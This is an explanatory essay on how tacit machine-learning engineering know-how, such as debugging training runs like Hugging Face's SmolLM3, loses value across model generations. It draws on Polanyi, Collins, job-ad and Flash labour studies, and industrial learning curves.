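# Tacit machine-learning engineering knowledge and how it loses value across model generations

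## What tacit engineering knowledge is, and four ways it loses value

Tacit machine-learning engineering knowledge is the know-how that people use to train neural networks but leave out of their papers. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training means changing the weights until the function fits a body of data. Much of the skill is in judging what to try next and whether an odd result comes from the method or a bug.

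Engineers at Hugging Face, a company that trains and hosts open models, were about to relaunch the main training run of a language model called SmolLM3 when they noticed that its error curve had become more jagged. They had just replaced the data loader, the program that feeds text to the chips, and the curve reminded them of a bug from years before, when their code had shuffled whole documents but not the pieces of text inside a batch. The new loader had a similar fault. It read each document straight through, so one long, low-quality code file could fill a batch.

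The story comes from Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long account of that run. Anybody might have suspected the new loader, but the engineers also knew which fault to look for because they had seen the old bug. It is hard to think of a research paper that could have taught them this.

A model generation is a period in which the leading models share an architecture (the general design of the network), a training recipe and a class of hardware. When a generation ends, some of this know-how stops being useful and some carries over unchanged. The first step in telling the two apart is to define "tacit".

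### Polanyi and Collins on tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) started with the example of a cyclist, who can keep her balance without being able to say how, and may even hold a wrong theory of how she does it. He explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to the ride while relying on many small muscular acts, which she knows only through the ride they add up to. If she turned her whole attention to her muscles, she would be unable to keep riding.

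Recognition works the same way. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi thought the list useless to a student who had not learned to apply it at the bedside. Reading a training curve is this kind of skill. Stas Bekman, an engineer whom Hugging Face quotes, compares the plots to heartbeat patterns, some good, some bad and some worrying. Polanyi did think such knowledge could be made partly explicit. Motion studies can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, which helps in training, but the learner must still find the knack of combining them.

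The best-known evidence on how such knowledge spreads between people concerns lasers. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the spread of the transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO2 laser, or TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and somebody who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and he interviewed their members. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had taken on some of their staff.

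Part of the trouble was secrecy. One scientist admitted to Collins that he told visitors the truth but not the whole truth. But the builders also did not know what mattered in their own machines. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A laboratory that tried to do this could not overcome the difficulties. Another group, which filed the electrodes roughly from templates, and an American group, which used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both had complete success.

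Collins's sample was small, at seven laboratories and one device, and he acknowledged that someone might still build the laser from published sources alone or reinvent it without reading anything. He also mentioned a later article with scale drawings and part numbers, but the American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors.

Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, gave a definition that suits engineering well: knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on by personal contact, but that nobody has set out, or can set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. His case was a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals. Western groups failed to match it for about twenty years, until a Moscow physicist came to work beside a team in Glasgow. He sorted what passes between people in such visits into five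 kinds:

- knowledge that the expert conceals, or that a journal has no room for;
- details that go unmentioned because expert and learner fix on different variables, so that the learner does not know what to ask;
- things one can show but not describe, such as the right amount of grease on the thread that holds the crystal;
- habits that matter although neither party has noticed them;
- abilities such as speaking one's native language, which people may never be able to spell out.

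Much of what machine-learning engineers know seems to belong to the first four kinds, which people can write down once somebody notices them and makes the effort. According to Commoncog, a website about expertise, researchers need weeks or months to draw out one body of expert skill.

### A training run from start to finish

A training run is one continuous attempt to fit a model's weights to data, from the start to the final saved copy. Hugging Face pre-trained SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, on eleven trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The run took nearly a month on 384 Nvidia H100 chips. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

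The data loader passes the model a batch of text. For each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss, or training error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows, averaged over the batch. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6.

Next the software computes the gradient, which is, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Each weight then moves a little in the opposite direction:

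new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

This is one gradient step, and a long run repeats it millions of times. The learning rate sets the size of the step. The learning rate and the batch size are hyperparameters, settings that people or a search procedure choose before or during training. Most engineers use a framework, a software library for writing and training models such as PyTorch or Megatron-LM, rather than program all this themselves.

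During the run, engineers watch the loss, which should fall quickly at first and then slowly. A sudden rise, called a loss spike, may pass or may ruin the run. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which training can resume after a crash. Engineers also test checkpoints with an evaluation harness, software that presents test items to a model, extracts its answers and scores them. These tests can reveal problems that the loss doesn't show. SmolLM3's loss looked fine, but poor test scores at about one trillion tokens led the team to restart the run. Further training follows pre-training and often includes RL post-training, in which the model generates answers or actions and an algorithm updates it according to a reward.

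### Why so much of it stays unwritten

Theory can settle the learning rate in a simple enough case. Suppose a model has one weight w and its loss is ½aw², a bowl whose steepness depends on a. The gradient is aw, so a step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. With a = 10, a learning rate of 0.05 halves the distance to the bottom at every step. At 0.19, the weight overshoots the bottom at every step but still converges. At 0.21, each overshoot is larger than the last and the loss grows without limit. Training diverges when η exceeds 2/a, which is 0.2 here. In a network with three billion weights, the steepness differs from one direction to another and changes during training, so the formula explains why runs blow up, but an engineer can't use it to calculate the right learning rate.

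Common sense can also mislead. Hugging Face notes that scientific papers from arXiv, which seem like excellent training data, can make small models worse, perhaps because their style is so narrow. Published advice may not transfer either. The SmolLM3 team tried a recommendation to make code a quarter of the training text, and English test scores dropped markedly in an ablation, a small experiment that changes one component and measures the effect. The team settled on a tenth.

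In December 2017 this state of affairs set off a public quarrel. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of Berkeley received a test-of-time award at NIPS, the field's main conference. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that the field's tricks worked but nobody could say why. François Chollet, also of Google, similarly spoke of "folklore and magic spells". In the passage that Bownds (2018) reproduced, Chollet gives the example of the learning rate, which researchers tune by their preferred methods without understanding why one is better than another.

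Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that engineers nearly always build things before theorists can explain them: people had telescopes before a theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought the complaint was dangerous, because the same attitude had once led researchers to drop neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods that came with proofs.

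In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) replied that both speakers had meant alchemy as a method that gets practical results, not as an insult. They wanted better experiments more than theorems, especially controlled experiments like those physicists use to explain a complicated system one piece at a time. After that reply, the two sides hardly differed on the facts. LeCun agreed that theory had not caught up with practice but denied that practitioners were to blame. When practice runs ahead of understanding, much of the skill will belong to the people who have done the work. The gap had not closed eight years later, when Hugging Face wrote that its engineers still did not fully understand why large runs become unstable.

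Technical reports on new models make the problem worse because, as the same engineers complain, they "only show what worked". Collins saw physicists write the same way. Above all, the Glasgow team learned patience from their visitor, who would spend days making tiny changes to the set-up before he believed a disappointing reading. Journal articles don't mention such persistence, and Collins proposed that experimenters state how many attempts a result took and how many it still takes. A count of failed runs would be just as useful to someone trying to repeat a training result.

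The material that engineers work with may also play a part. In *Data-Based Craft*, Hopf, Joshi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 65 data scientists in 25 organisations and found that they shape their data and models as well as the finished product, moving back and forth among them in no fixed order. Laboratory technicians, by contrast, mostly work with instruments that arrive ready to use. The interviewees came from many kinds of firms, and few are likely to have trained a large language model, but the description fits the SmolLM3 team, who rebuilt their data, loader and model in turn.

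### Four ways know-how loses value

The simplest way tacit knowledge loses value is that the person forgets it through disuse. An engineer who spends three years managing others without looking at training curves will probably be slower at reading them afterwards, though the skill is still as valuable to colleagues who kept it up. Organisations can also lose knowledge when the people who have it leave. Management writers call this *corporate amnesia*, and *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) gives it as a reason for putting experts' knowledge into words before they go.

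Knowledge becomes obsolete when the thing it concerns is no longer used, even if people remember it perfectly. The loader that Hugging Face dropped before the jagged-curve episode had its own defect. It built one giant index that grew with the number of steps, which slowed long runs. Someone who already knew this could have spared the team a search, but the knowledge was of no further use to them once they had switched loaders. Obsolete knowledge can become useful again. If researchers gave up neural networks for a decade, as LeCun recalled, demand for skill at training them must have mostly disappeared in those years, and the skill has since become very valuable.

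Codification means turning know-how into a written rule, a formula, a software default or an automatic check. This happened with the TEA laser. Two Canadian firms bought rights to the design and began to make finished lasers, and one British laboratory bought a laser after failing to build its own. In machine learning, know-how is usually codified in a baseline, an existing design and its settings from which a new project starts. The Qwen models started from the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Kimi K2 started from that of DeepSeek-V3. As Hugging Face points out, a team that starts from a baseline inherits the results of thousands of experiments it did not have to run.

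Automation goes further because a machine does the work case by case. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, built around a language model, that reads a machine-learning paper and writes the code for it. The program studies the code of related papers, runs its own attempt, and uses the error messages and scores to make repairs. It also collects practices that recur across groups of similar papers. On 40 recent papers, its code's performance differed from the official code's by an average of 10.04 per cent.

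This is a good result, but it cannot show how much tacit knowledge remains out of reach. Li and colleagues count a decision as tacit only if the program cannot settle it from the paper but can settle it with all this further material, so their definition excludes whatever the program never recovers. Collins expects a good deal to remain out of reach. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), he and his co-author Thorne hold that scientists judge which papers to take seriously using knowledge that forms in conversation within small, closed groups, and that language models cannot currently reach this knowledge. If they are right, we should expect automation to come first to skills whose evidence is in logs and code, and later, if at all, to skills that people pick up in conversation.

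Codification and automation make knowledge less scarce, but it remains true and in daily use. For example, Adam, the most common rule for turning gradients into weight changes, has a setting called β2 that is usually 0.999. Knowing this is useful, but no employer will pay for it because the software fills in the value. This loss of value is easy to confuse with obsolescence, but people can drop an obsolete skill, whereas they may still need one that has become a software default if the default fails.

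Default settings sometimes fail. Recht later explained that one of the examples of unstable training in Rahimi's speech came from a change in how a computer rounded numbers, which turned Adam's default β2 of 0.999 into 1. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients that starts at zero, and it corrects for that start by dividing the average after t steps by 1 − β2^t. When β2 is 1, the divisor is zero and the run breaks. Someone who had only ever accepted the default would have had a hard time finding the cause.

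### Six layers of skill

A skill's risk of becoming obsolete depends on what the skill is about. The table sorts skills into six layers, from those that assume the least about the model and the machinery to those that assume the most. The examples in the last four rows come from Hugging Face.

| Layer | Example of a skill | What would make it obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental method | Changing one thing at a time and comparing the result with a baseline | No change of model or machine |
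| Gradient-based training in general | Recognising a learning rate that is too high, or batches in a bad order | A way of training that does without gradients |
| Architecture family | Adjusting how a transformer, the design behind most language models, encodes word positions before it trains on longer texts | A successor to the transformer |
| Training recipe | Holding back the best data for the last stages of pre-training | A different sequence of stages |
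| Framework | Knowing which data loader slows down on long runs | A move to another library, or a rewrite of this one |
| Hardware | Keeping a spare machine ready with the training data already on it | New chips, or another way of storing data |

The first two layers are general craft, which stays useful when the architecture, framework and hardware change. The other four are tied knowledge, whose value depends on a particular architecture, recipe, framework or chip staying in use.

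Skills usually draw on more than one layer. In the case of the jagged curve, the engineers knew that the order of the data affects the loss, which is true of any network that learns by gradient steps. They also knew that a long file of bad code might fill a batch, which is specific to one kind of training data. To find where the loader read its documents, they needed to know one particular framework. If they switched libraries, only their knowledge of that framework would stop being useful.

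The layers also overlap. Recht observed that people adjust their architectures until the usual optimisers can fit them, so a faster optimiser may do worse on those models. Some apparently general knowledge of gradient training may therefore be knowledge of the architectures that survived this selection. The layers also won't necessarily lose value in the order of the rows, since a company can keep a cluster of chips for years and change its training recipe twice in that time.

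## How fast technical skills lose value: a model and the measured rates

The simplest model of how fast each layer of skill loses value is exponential decay, in which a skill loses the same fraction of its value every year. After t years, it keeps a share exp(−dt) of its initial value, where d is the rate of loss. Its half-life, the time it takes to lose half its value, is ln 2 divided by d, or about 0.69/d. A rate of 0.069 a year gives a half-life of ten years.

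A mixture of skills is a sum of such terms:

V(t) = Σ wᵢ exp(−dᵢt)

The weight wᵢ is component i's share of the total value at the start, so the weights add up to 1. The rate dᵢ is how fast that component loses value, and it combines the effects of forgetting, obsolescence, codification and automation.

Suppose that general craft makes up 50% of the value of an engineer's know-how and has a half-life of ten years. Knowledge of an architecture and its training recipe makes up 30%, with a half-life of three years, and knowledge of a framework and its chips makes up 20%, with a half-life of one year. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

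| Years | General craft | Architecture and recipe | Framework and chips | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.238 | 0.100 | 0.805 |
| 3 | 0.406 | 0.150 | 0.025 | 0.581 |
| 6 | 0.330 | 0.075 | 0.003 | 0.408 |

The mixture loses about a fifth of its value in the first year, but in the sixth year it loses only a tenth of what is left. The loss slows because most of the perishable knowledge has gone by then and general craft makes up four-fifths of the remainder, even though each component still decays at its original rate.

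For the same reason, no single half-life fits the mixture. Half the value disappears in about 4.2 years, but the remainder takes another seven years to halve. Someone who measured only the first year's loss would calculate a half-life of 3.2 years and expect 27 per cent of the value to remain after six years, when 41 per cent does.

The formula also assumes that each component is useful on its own, which is often false, as it was for SmolLM3's jagged curve. If a job needs all three components together, and each exponential is an independent probability that its component still applies, we should multiply the terms instead of adding them. The combined half-life then drops to about eight months.

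An engineer's knowledge of a framework keeps its value until her employer changes frameworks, then loses most of it at once. The smooth curve describes the average over many engineers whose employers switch at random times but at a steady rate.

### What employers stop asking for

Job advertisements can be used to measure real rates because they list the skills employers want. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, used 22.7 million online job ads from 2007 and 2019, in which the analytics firm Burning Glass Technologies had identified about 15,000 skills. They counted a skill as old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and by 2019 had either vanished or become a fifth as frequent. They counted a skill as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and had been either absent or twenty times rarer in 2007. They say the thresholds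 are arbitrary but report that other choices made little difference.

The mix of firms that advertise online also changed over those twelve years, so Deming and Noray compared ads for the same occupation, from the same employer, in the same city. About 29 per cent of the 2019 ads asked for at least one new skill. The share was 47 per cent in computer and mathematical jobs and under 20 per cent in education, law and social services. About 16 per cent of the 2007 computer and mathematical ads listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. Obsolete skills included Adobe Flash and the Solaris operating system, while Python was among the fastest-growing skills.

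The 16 per cent is the share of ads that lost at least one skill, not the rate at which skills decay. The average ad, across all occupations, listed nine skills. If each affected ad lost only one of nine, fewer than 2 per cent of the listed requirements became obsolete in twelve years. The test for an old skill is also strict, since a skill that became 70 per cent rarer would not count.

In computer jobs, ads with a new skill were about three times as common as ads with a dying one, even though the threshold for counting a skill as new was harder to meet. An engineer's old knowledge can therefore shrink as a share of what her job requires while employers still want all of it. About 41 per cent of ads for technical jobs asked for a new skill, whether the employer wanted a beginner or someone with twelve years' experience. In other occupations the share was 29 per cent for beginners and 24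 per cent for people with four or more years' experience.

Deming and Noray explain the effect on careers as a race between learning and obsolescence. In their model, a worker's earnings in year t of a career are

w × (H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

where w is the going wage, H is what the worker learned in school, a is what she adds each year on the job, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. This is the decay formula with a single rate of loss and with learning added. Take H = 1 and a = 0.1, again only as an illustration. If 2 per cent of tasks change each year, she earns 1.63 times her starting pay after ten years. At 5 per cent she earns 1.20 times as much, and at 10 per cent she earns 0.70 times as much, although she has learned equally fast in all three cases.

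Actual earnings follow the milder version of this pattern. In American survey data for 2009 to 2017, graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45 per cent more than a comparison group of other graduates early in their careers, but only 33 per cent more at age 50. Pay grew with age in both groups, but by a smaller percentage for the technical graduates. The shrinking lead seems to be tied to the job rather than the degree. People with other degrees who took technical jobs started nearly 40 per cent ahead and were 20 per cent ahead within a decade, whereas technical graduates in other kinds of work increased their lead over time. The share of computer science and engineering graduates in computer or engineering jobs fell from 59 per cent at age 26 to 41 per cent at 50, almost entirely because more of them went into management.

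Obsolescence may not be the reason. A good engineer may become a manager because it pays better, and Deming and Noray accept that career ladders and access to training also affect earnings. Their best evidence that career ladders are not the whole explanation comes from older newspaper ads, which show that the earnings gap between young and older technical workers widened and narrowed with the rate of skill change. Between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, as personal computers arrived, the rate of skill change in technical jobs more than doubled. Young technical workers had earned about the same premium as older ones, but in the 1980s theirs was larger by 18 and then 24 per cent. By the late 1990s, when skill change had slowed, the gap was down to 8 per cent.

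### When demand collapses and pay does not

When a skill loses value, the people who have it need not earn less. An example is Flash, Adobe's toolkit for building games, advertisements and applications for web pages. On 29 April 2010 Steve Jobs announced that Apple would not support Flash on the iPhone, iPad or iPod. Horton and Tambe (2020), in *The Death of a Technical Skill*, studied what happened next in a large online labour market, where employers label each job with the skills it needs and a digital punch clock records the hours. They identified 1,871 workers who had earned money from Flash before the announcement, and compared Flash specialists with similar workers who specialised in other computing skills.

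Job openings for Flash fell by more than 80 per cent between 2010 and 2015. At a constant rate of decline, that means demand halved at least every 2.2 years. Yet hourly pay for Flash work did not fall. Each opening drew about as many applicants as before, and employers found it no easier to fill. Average hours for those who kept doing Flash work rose from about 40 a month to nearly 60.

The explanation is that workers left Flash as fast as the jobs disappeared. The outflow peaked about five months after the announcement, while openings were still fairly plentiful, and newcomers chose other skills. Their quick exit is surprising, because Horton and Tambe estimate that even an experienced programmer needed months or years of sustained effort to learn Flash, and they found that experience in it did not fully carry over to other work.

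Their model shows why people might leave before their pay drops. Imagine a small market for a dying skill A and a vast market for a lasting skill B. A career has two periods. A beginner in either skill produces only a fraction y of what an experienced worker produces, and everybody values next period's pay at a fraction β of this period's. Someone who starts in A will have to begin again in B when A disappears, so she gives up a period as an experienced worker. She will accept this only if A pays enough extra now:

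wage in A ÷ wage in B = 1 + β(1 − y)/y

With y = 0.8 and β = 0.9, employers must pay 22.5 per cent more for the dying skill (A) than for the lasting one (B), as long as they still need some beginners in A. If demand falls so far that they need none, pay in A drops until experienced workers are indifferent between staying and starting again as beginners in B, which here happens at 80 per cent of the wage in B. A fall in demand can push pay up or down, depending on its size and on how hard it is to retrain.

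The revised version of *The Death of a Technical Skill* (2025) makes the same argument by treating the skill a programmer picks up on a project as hidden pay. This hidden pay lost value as soon as Flash had no future, even though the hourly rate stayed the same. People near the end of their careers had less reason to care. The earlier version reports that older workers were more likely to stay with Flash and that their pay and hours fell, while younger workers saw modest increases.

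High pay for specialists in an ageing machine-learning framework would therefore be poor evidence that their knowledge will stay valuable, since it may only mean that younger engineers have stopped learning the framework. Horton and Tambe (2025) conclude that employers can't escape a skills shortage by keeping old technology, because workers will avoid it unless it pays considerably more. But freelancers on short projects can switch technologies more easily than staff at a large company, so workers may adjust more slowly outside freelancing.

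### Forgetting in shipyards and aircraft factories

The Flash specialists still knew Flash when they left it. An organisation can also lose know-how that it still needs. Economists study this with the learning curve, the observation that a factory uses less labour per unit as it gains experience:

L = A × E^θ

Here L is the labour needed for one unit, A is a constant, E is experience, and θ is a negative number. Economists usually measure experience by the number of units produced so far. In early aircraft production, each doubling of experience cut the labour needed by about 20 per cent, which makes θ about −0.32. To allow for forgetting, economists let E shrink over time, so that recent production counts for more than older production.

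The classic case is the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, concluded that knowledge gained in production depreciates rapidly. Hidalgo, quoted in the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts their estimate at 15 to 25 per cent a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building ships would lose half its experience in roughly two to four months.

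Later work has undermined this figure. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used primary records from the National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships. He found much lower rates of forgetting and thought that the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's range as 3 to 6 per cent a month and infers that an idle yard loses half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for 6 per cent, but at 3 per cent it would take nearly two years.

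Even a large loss of experience has a limited effect on output. On a 20 per cent learning curve, a yard that loses half its experience needs 25 per cent more labour per ship. The half-life of performance is therefore longer than that of knowledge, and the two are easy to confuse when quoting these studies.

Estimates differ partly because forgetting is hard to detect when production is steady. Benkard points out in *Learning and Forgetting* that a 20 per cent learning rate may fit the same data as a 25 per cent learning rate with 5 per cent forgetting. He studied the Lockheed L-1011, an airliner whose output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984. Labour per plane fell to 226,000 hours by plane 112, about a sixth of what the first had needed, and then rose again, which should not happen on an ordinary learning curve. Benkard thought a strike in late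 1977 could not explain the rise, because output was already very low and labour per plane peaked again in 1980.

He favoured forgetting as the explanation, though perhaps no individual had forgotten anything. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often could not rehire them when orders recovered. Union rules made this worse by letting senior workers claim better positions as they opened up, or displace junior workers during layoffs, so one vacancy might put as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs.

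Benkard also found that experience carried over only partly from one version of the plane to the next. From 1978 Lockheed built a variant with a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment alongside the older versions. This is perhaps the closest industrial parallel to a change of AI model generation, because the firm kept building planes but still had to relearn part of the work. The comparison is limited because most of the learning in an aircraft factory comes from workers repeating the same tasks, while an AI laboratory rarely trains the same model many times.

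### The age of references in AI papers

One measure from within AI research is the age of the papers that researchers cite. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) covers about 300,000 preprints in 15 fields. In four AI fields, the mean age of a reference fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022. Over the same period, it barely changed on average in other parts of computer science and rose in particle physics and some areas of mathematics.

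The artificial intelligence category exaggerates the fall, because the mean age in its papers dropped from 17.6 years in 2013 to 12.2 a year later. The average for the other three fields fell from 10.5 years to 6.6, a drop of 37 per cent, compared with 45 per cent when all four are included. In machine learning, the most relevant field here, the mean age fell from 10.9 to 7.6 years and hardly changed after 2019.

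Nguyen and Eger attribute the change to the speed of the field, where new results quickly replace old ones, rather than to researchers neglecting good old work. Growth in the number of papers may have a similar effect. If the number of papers published each year grows at a constant rate g, the average age of all existing papers is 1/g. Yearly preprint submissions in the four AI fields rose from about 3,000 in 2013 to 37,600 in 2022, a growth rate of roughly 0.28 a year. If the literature had always grown at this rate, a researcher who picked references at random would cite papers with an average age of 3.6 years, even if no old result had lost its value. Preprint numbers probably overstate the growth of research itself, since more people began posting their papers online.

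Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Citation Amnesia* that the trend extends beyond fast-moving fields. They sampled papers across 20 broad fields from a database of some 240 million and found that many fields, including psychology, had begun to cite less old work. The decline was steepest in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. It was 12.8 per cent from a peak in 2015, or 10.4 per cent after adjusting for the number of papers. Wahle and colleagues suggest that pressure to publish, reviewers' preferences and the spread of preprints may contribute.

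Their adjustment does not settle the question, because it divides the mean citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers, and the average age of a literature depends on its growth rate, not its size. Both explanations could be partly true. But if Wahle and colleagues are right about habits and incentives, some of the fall in citation age does not reflect knowledge becoming obsolete.

In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) examined 71,500 NLP papers and found that citations to a paper usually peak a year after publication and then decay exponentially, with a half-life of about four years. This half-life measures attention to a paper, which can fall while its method remains useful. Researchers train networks by gradient descent every day without citing its inventor, and a method that has become a software default may lose citations because everyone uses it.

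### The popular half-lives

None of the studies above produced the half-lives of five years, or only two and a half, that articles about retraining often give for technical skills. People usually repeat these figures without saying which skills they mean, what counts as value, or when anyone measured it, and without those details we can't use them to estimate how fast a particular skill loses value.

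The job ads allow a rough test of the popular half-lives. Only about 16 per cent of the computer ads of 2007 listed a skill that was less than a fifth as frequent by 2019, which is how Deming and Noray define an old skill. If demand for a typical technical skill halved every five years, 19 per cent of it would remain after twelve years, and if it halved every two and a half years, 4 per cent would remain. At either rate, nearly every common skill in the 2007 ads would have counted as old by 2019. The popular figures are therefore far too pessimistic about what employers ask for, although they could still hold for pay or scarcity, which might fall faster than mentions in ads.

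Particular skills can lose value that fast. Demand for Flash halved in a little over two years, but Horton and Tambe chose Flash because it died out, and choosing Python could give a very different half-life.

### What the measures leave out

None of these studies measures tacit machine-learning skill directly. Job ads list only skills that employers can name. Between 2007 and 2019 the share of ads for technical jobs that mentioned machine learning or artificial intelligence rose from 3.9 to 20.4 per cent, but those terms cover both someone who has finished an online course and someone who can tell from a loss curve that the data are in the wrong order. The Flash study tracks a whole tool, so it cannot separate knowledge of Adobe's software from the debugging habits programmers took to their next jobs. Factory records give hours per ship or plane but don't show who knew what. Citations track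 written knowledge, which is almost the opposite of tacit knowledge.

A direct test would have to observe people at work. Researchers could give the same failing training runs to engineers who last trained a model in 2018, 2021 or 2024, and record which faults each group found and how long they took. If the faults came from different layers, the results would give a rough rate of loss for each layer. The test would also have to include engineers who had kept working on older systems throughout, to distinguish what the others had forgotten from what had become obsolete.

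## Debugging a pre-training run

Debugging a training run means finding out why it is slower, less stable or less effective than it should be. The cause may lie in the data, the code, the numerics (how the chips store and round numbers), the optimisation settings or the hardware. An engineer starts from a symptom, lists its possible causes, and looks for the test that needs the least time and compute to distinguish them. She changes one thing at a time, then compares the repaired run with the faulty one to confirm the fix.

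| Possible cause | A cheap test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Read the text in the batches where the symptom began | Repeated, garbled or badly ordered text |
| Code | Train a small model with and without the suspect component | Two runs that should match do not |
| Numerics | Repeat the same steps at higher precision | The symptom disappears |
| Optimisation | Resume from a checkpoint with a lower learning rate | The loss recovers |
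| Hardware | Repeat the same steps on other machines | The symptom stays with one machine |

These tests can mislead. A lower learning rate may calm a run whose real fault is a rounding error, for instance.

The SmolLM3 team went through this procedure within hours of first launching the run, when throughput, the number of tokens the cluster processes per second, fell sharply. According to Hugging Face, the dataset was larger than in the trial runs, more steps were planned, and the hardware might have deteriorated under load. The engineers suspected hardware first. The biggest drop coincided with slow disk reads, which occurred because the shared storage system had run short of space and was moving parts of the 24-terabyte dataset elsewhere. The engineers copied the data to each machine's own drives, but sharp individual drops continued.

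Next they ran the job on a single machine and saw the same drops on every machine they tried. This test needed only 8 of the 384 chips and ruled out a bad machine. They then cut the number of steps, the last remaining variable, from 3.2 million to 32,000, and the drops became smaller. This pointed to the data loader, since most other components treat each batch the same regardless of the run's length. The same job with an older loader had no drops.

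In *GeoGalactica*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) describe a similar search for a fault in the code. They were continuing to pre-train an existing model with 30 billion weights, and at the second step the loss jumped to the level of an untrained network. They suspected an error in converting the old weights, but the jump also occurred with models released for their own framework. They then trained a model from scratch for a few steps, saved a checkpoint and reloaded it, and training continued normally. A checkpoint includes the optimiser's state, such as Adam's running averages, whereas in the failing runs the software had to create that state afresh. The fault was therefore probably in the code that creates the state, and a fix someone had posted on GitHub solved the problem.

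It is hard to keep changing one thing at a time when time is short. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In early runs, the work was spread less and less evenly across the experts until some collapsed and the loss stopped improving. Several changes helped for a while, but the trouble returned, so the engineers made six changes at once. One was the z-loss, a small penalty that keeps a model's raw scores from drifting, but a bug had set its weight to zero, so it had no effect. It is hard to tell which of the other changes mattered, and later teams may copy all of them.

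### Bugs that produce no error message

A crash usually shows where the program failed, but a silent bug lets the run continue and leaves the model worse than it should be, so somebody must first notice it. This is especially hard with neural networks because gradient descent adjusts the working parts of the model to make up for the faulty ones, so the loss keeps falling.

Hardware can also return incorrect results without reporting an error, as some machines in Lin and colleagues' cluster did. Before discovering this, the team had blamed unstable training on a 16-bit number format and switched to 32 bits, but then saw gradients about a billion in size. They found by accident that the gradients returned to normal if each chip processed two samples at a time instead of one. They later learned that they had been using faulty machines during these experiments, and had to repeat most of the experiments.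 They found the faulty machines through repeated screening.

Even an accurate loss curve can fail to show a problem. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that the outputs of one or two experts in the last layers of a mixture-of-experts model grew explosively while the loss barely changed. The engineers detected this by recording the size of every expert's output and comparing the largest with the median. Collecting such records can slow training considerably. A job on 4,096 chips produces nearly six million messages per step, and gathering them inside the training loop would have doubled the step time. The team sent them to a separate server instead, which cut the delay to about a tenth of a second.

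### SmolLM3: a restart after one trillion tokens

When the SmolLM3 team relaunched with its new loader and reshuffled data, the logs looked normal for two days. The engineers had saved checkpoints from SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights trained with a similar recipe, so they could compare the two models after the same number of tokens. At about one trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was doing worse than SmolLM2, despite having nearly twice as many weights and better data. Its loss was still falling and its test scores were still rising, but too slowly. The scores might have seemed acceptable if the engineers hadn't had SmolLM2's checkpoints for comparison.

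The team had tested every change in architecture and data between the two models, so it turned to the training software. The most obvious untested difference was tensor parallelism, which splits a model's weight matrices across several chips. SmolLM2 fitted on one chip, but SmolLM3 needed two. Nobody had suspected tensor parallelism, because the trial runs at three billion weights had used it and given sensible results. But an ablation compares two runs, and if both have the same bug, the comparison can still look right.

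To test whether tensor parallelism was the cause, the engineers trained a model of 1.7 billion weights with SmolLM3's architecture, data and settings, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The version with tensor parallelism had a consistently higher loss and lower test scores. They compared the weights of the two versions and found the bug. Before training, each chip fills its part of the weight matrices with random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. Both chips had used the same seed, so their initial weights were correlated.

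Suppose a layer has four units, two on each chip. If both chips draw the same random numbers for their initial weights, units 3 and 4 start as copies of units 1 and 2. Units with identical incoming and outgoing weights compute the same thing and receive the same gradient, so ordinary gradient descent never separates them, and the layer has only two useful units. Hugging Face does not say how far the duplication went in SmolLM3, but this mechanism would explain why a three-billion-weight model performed like a much smaller one.

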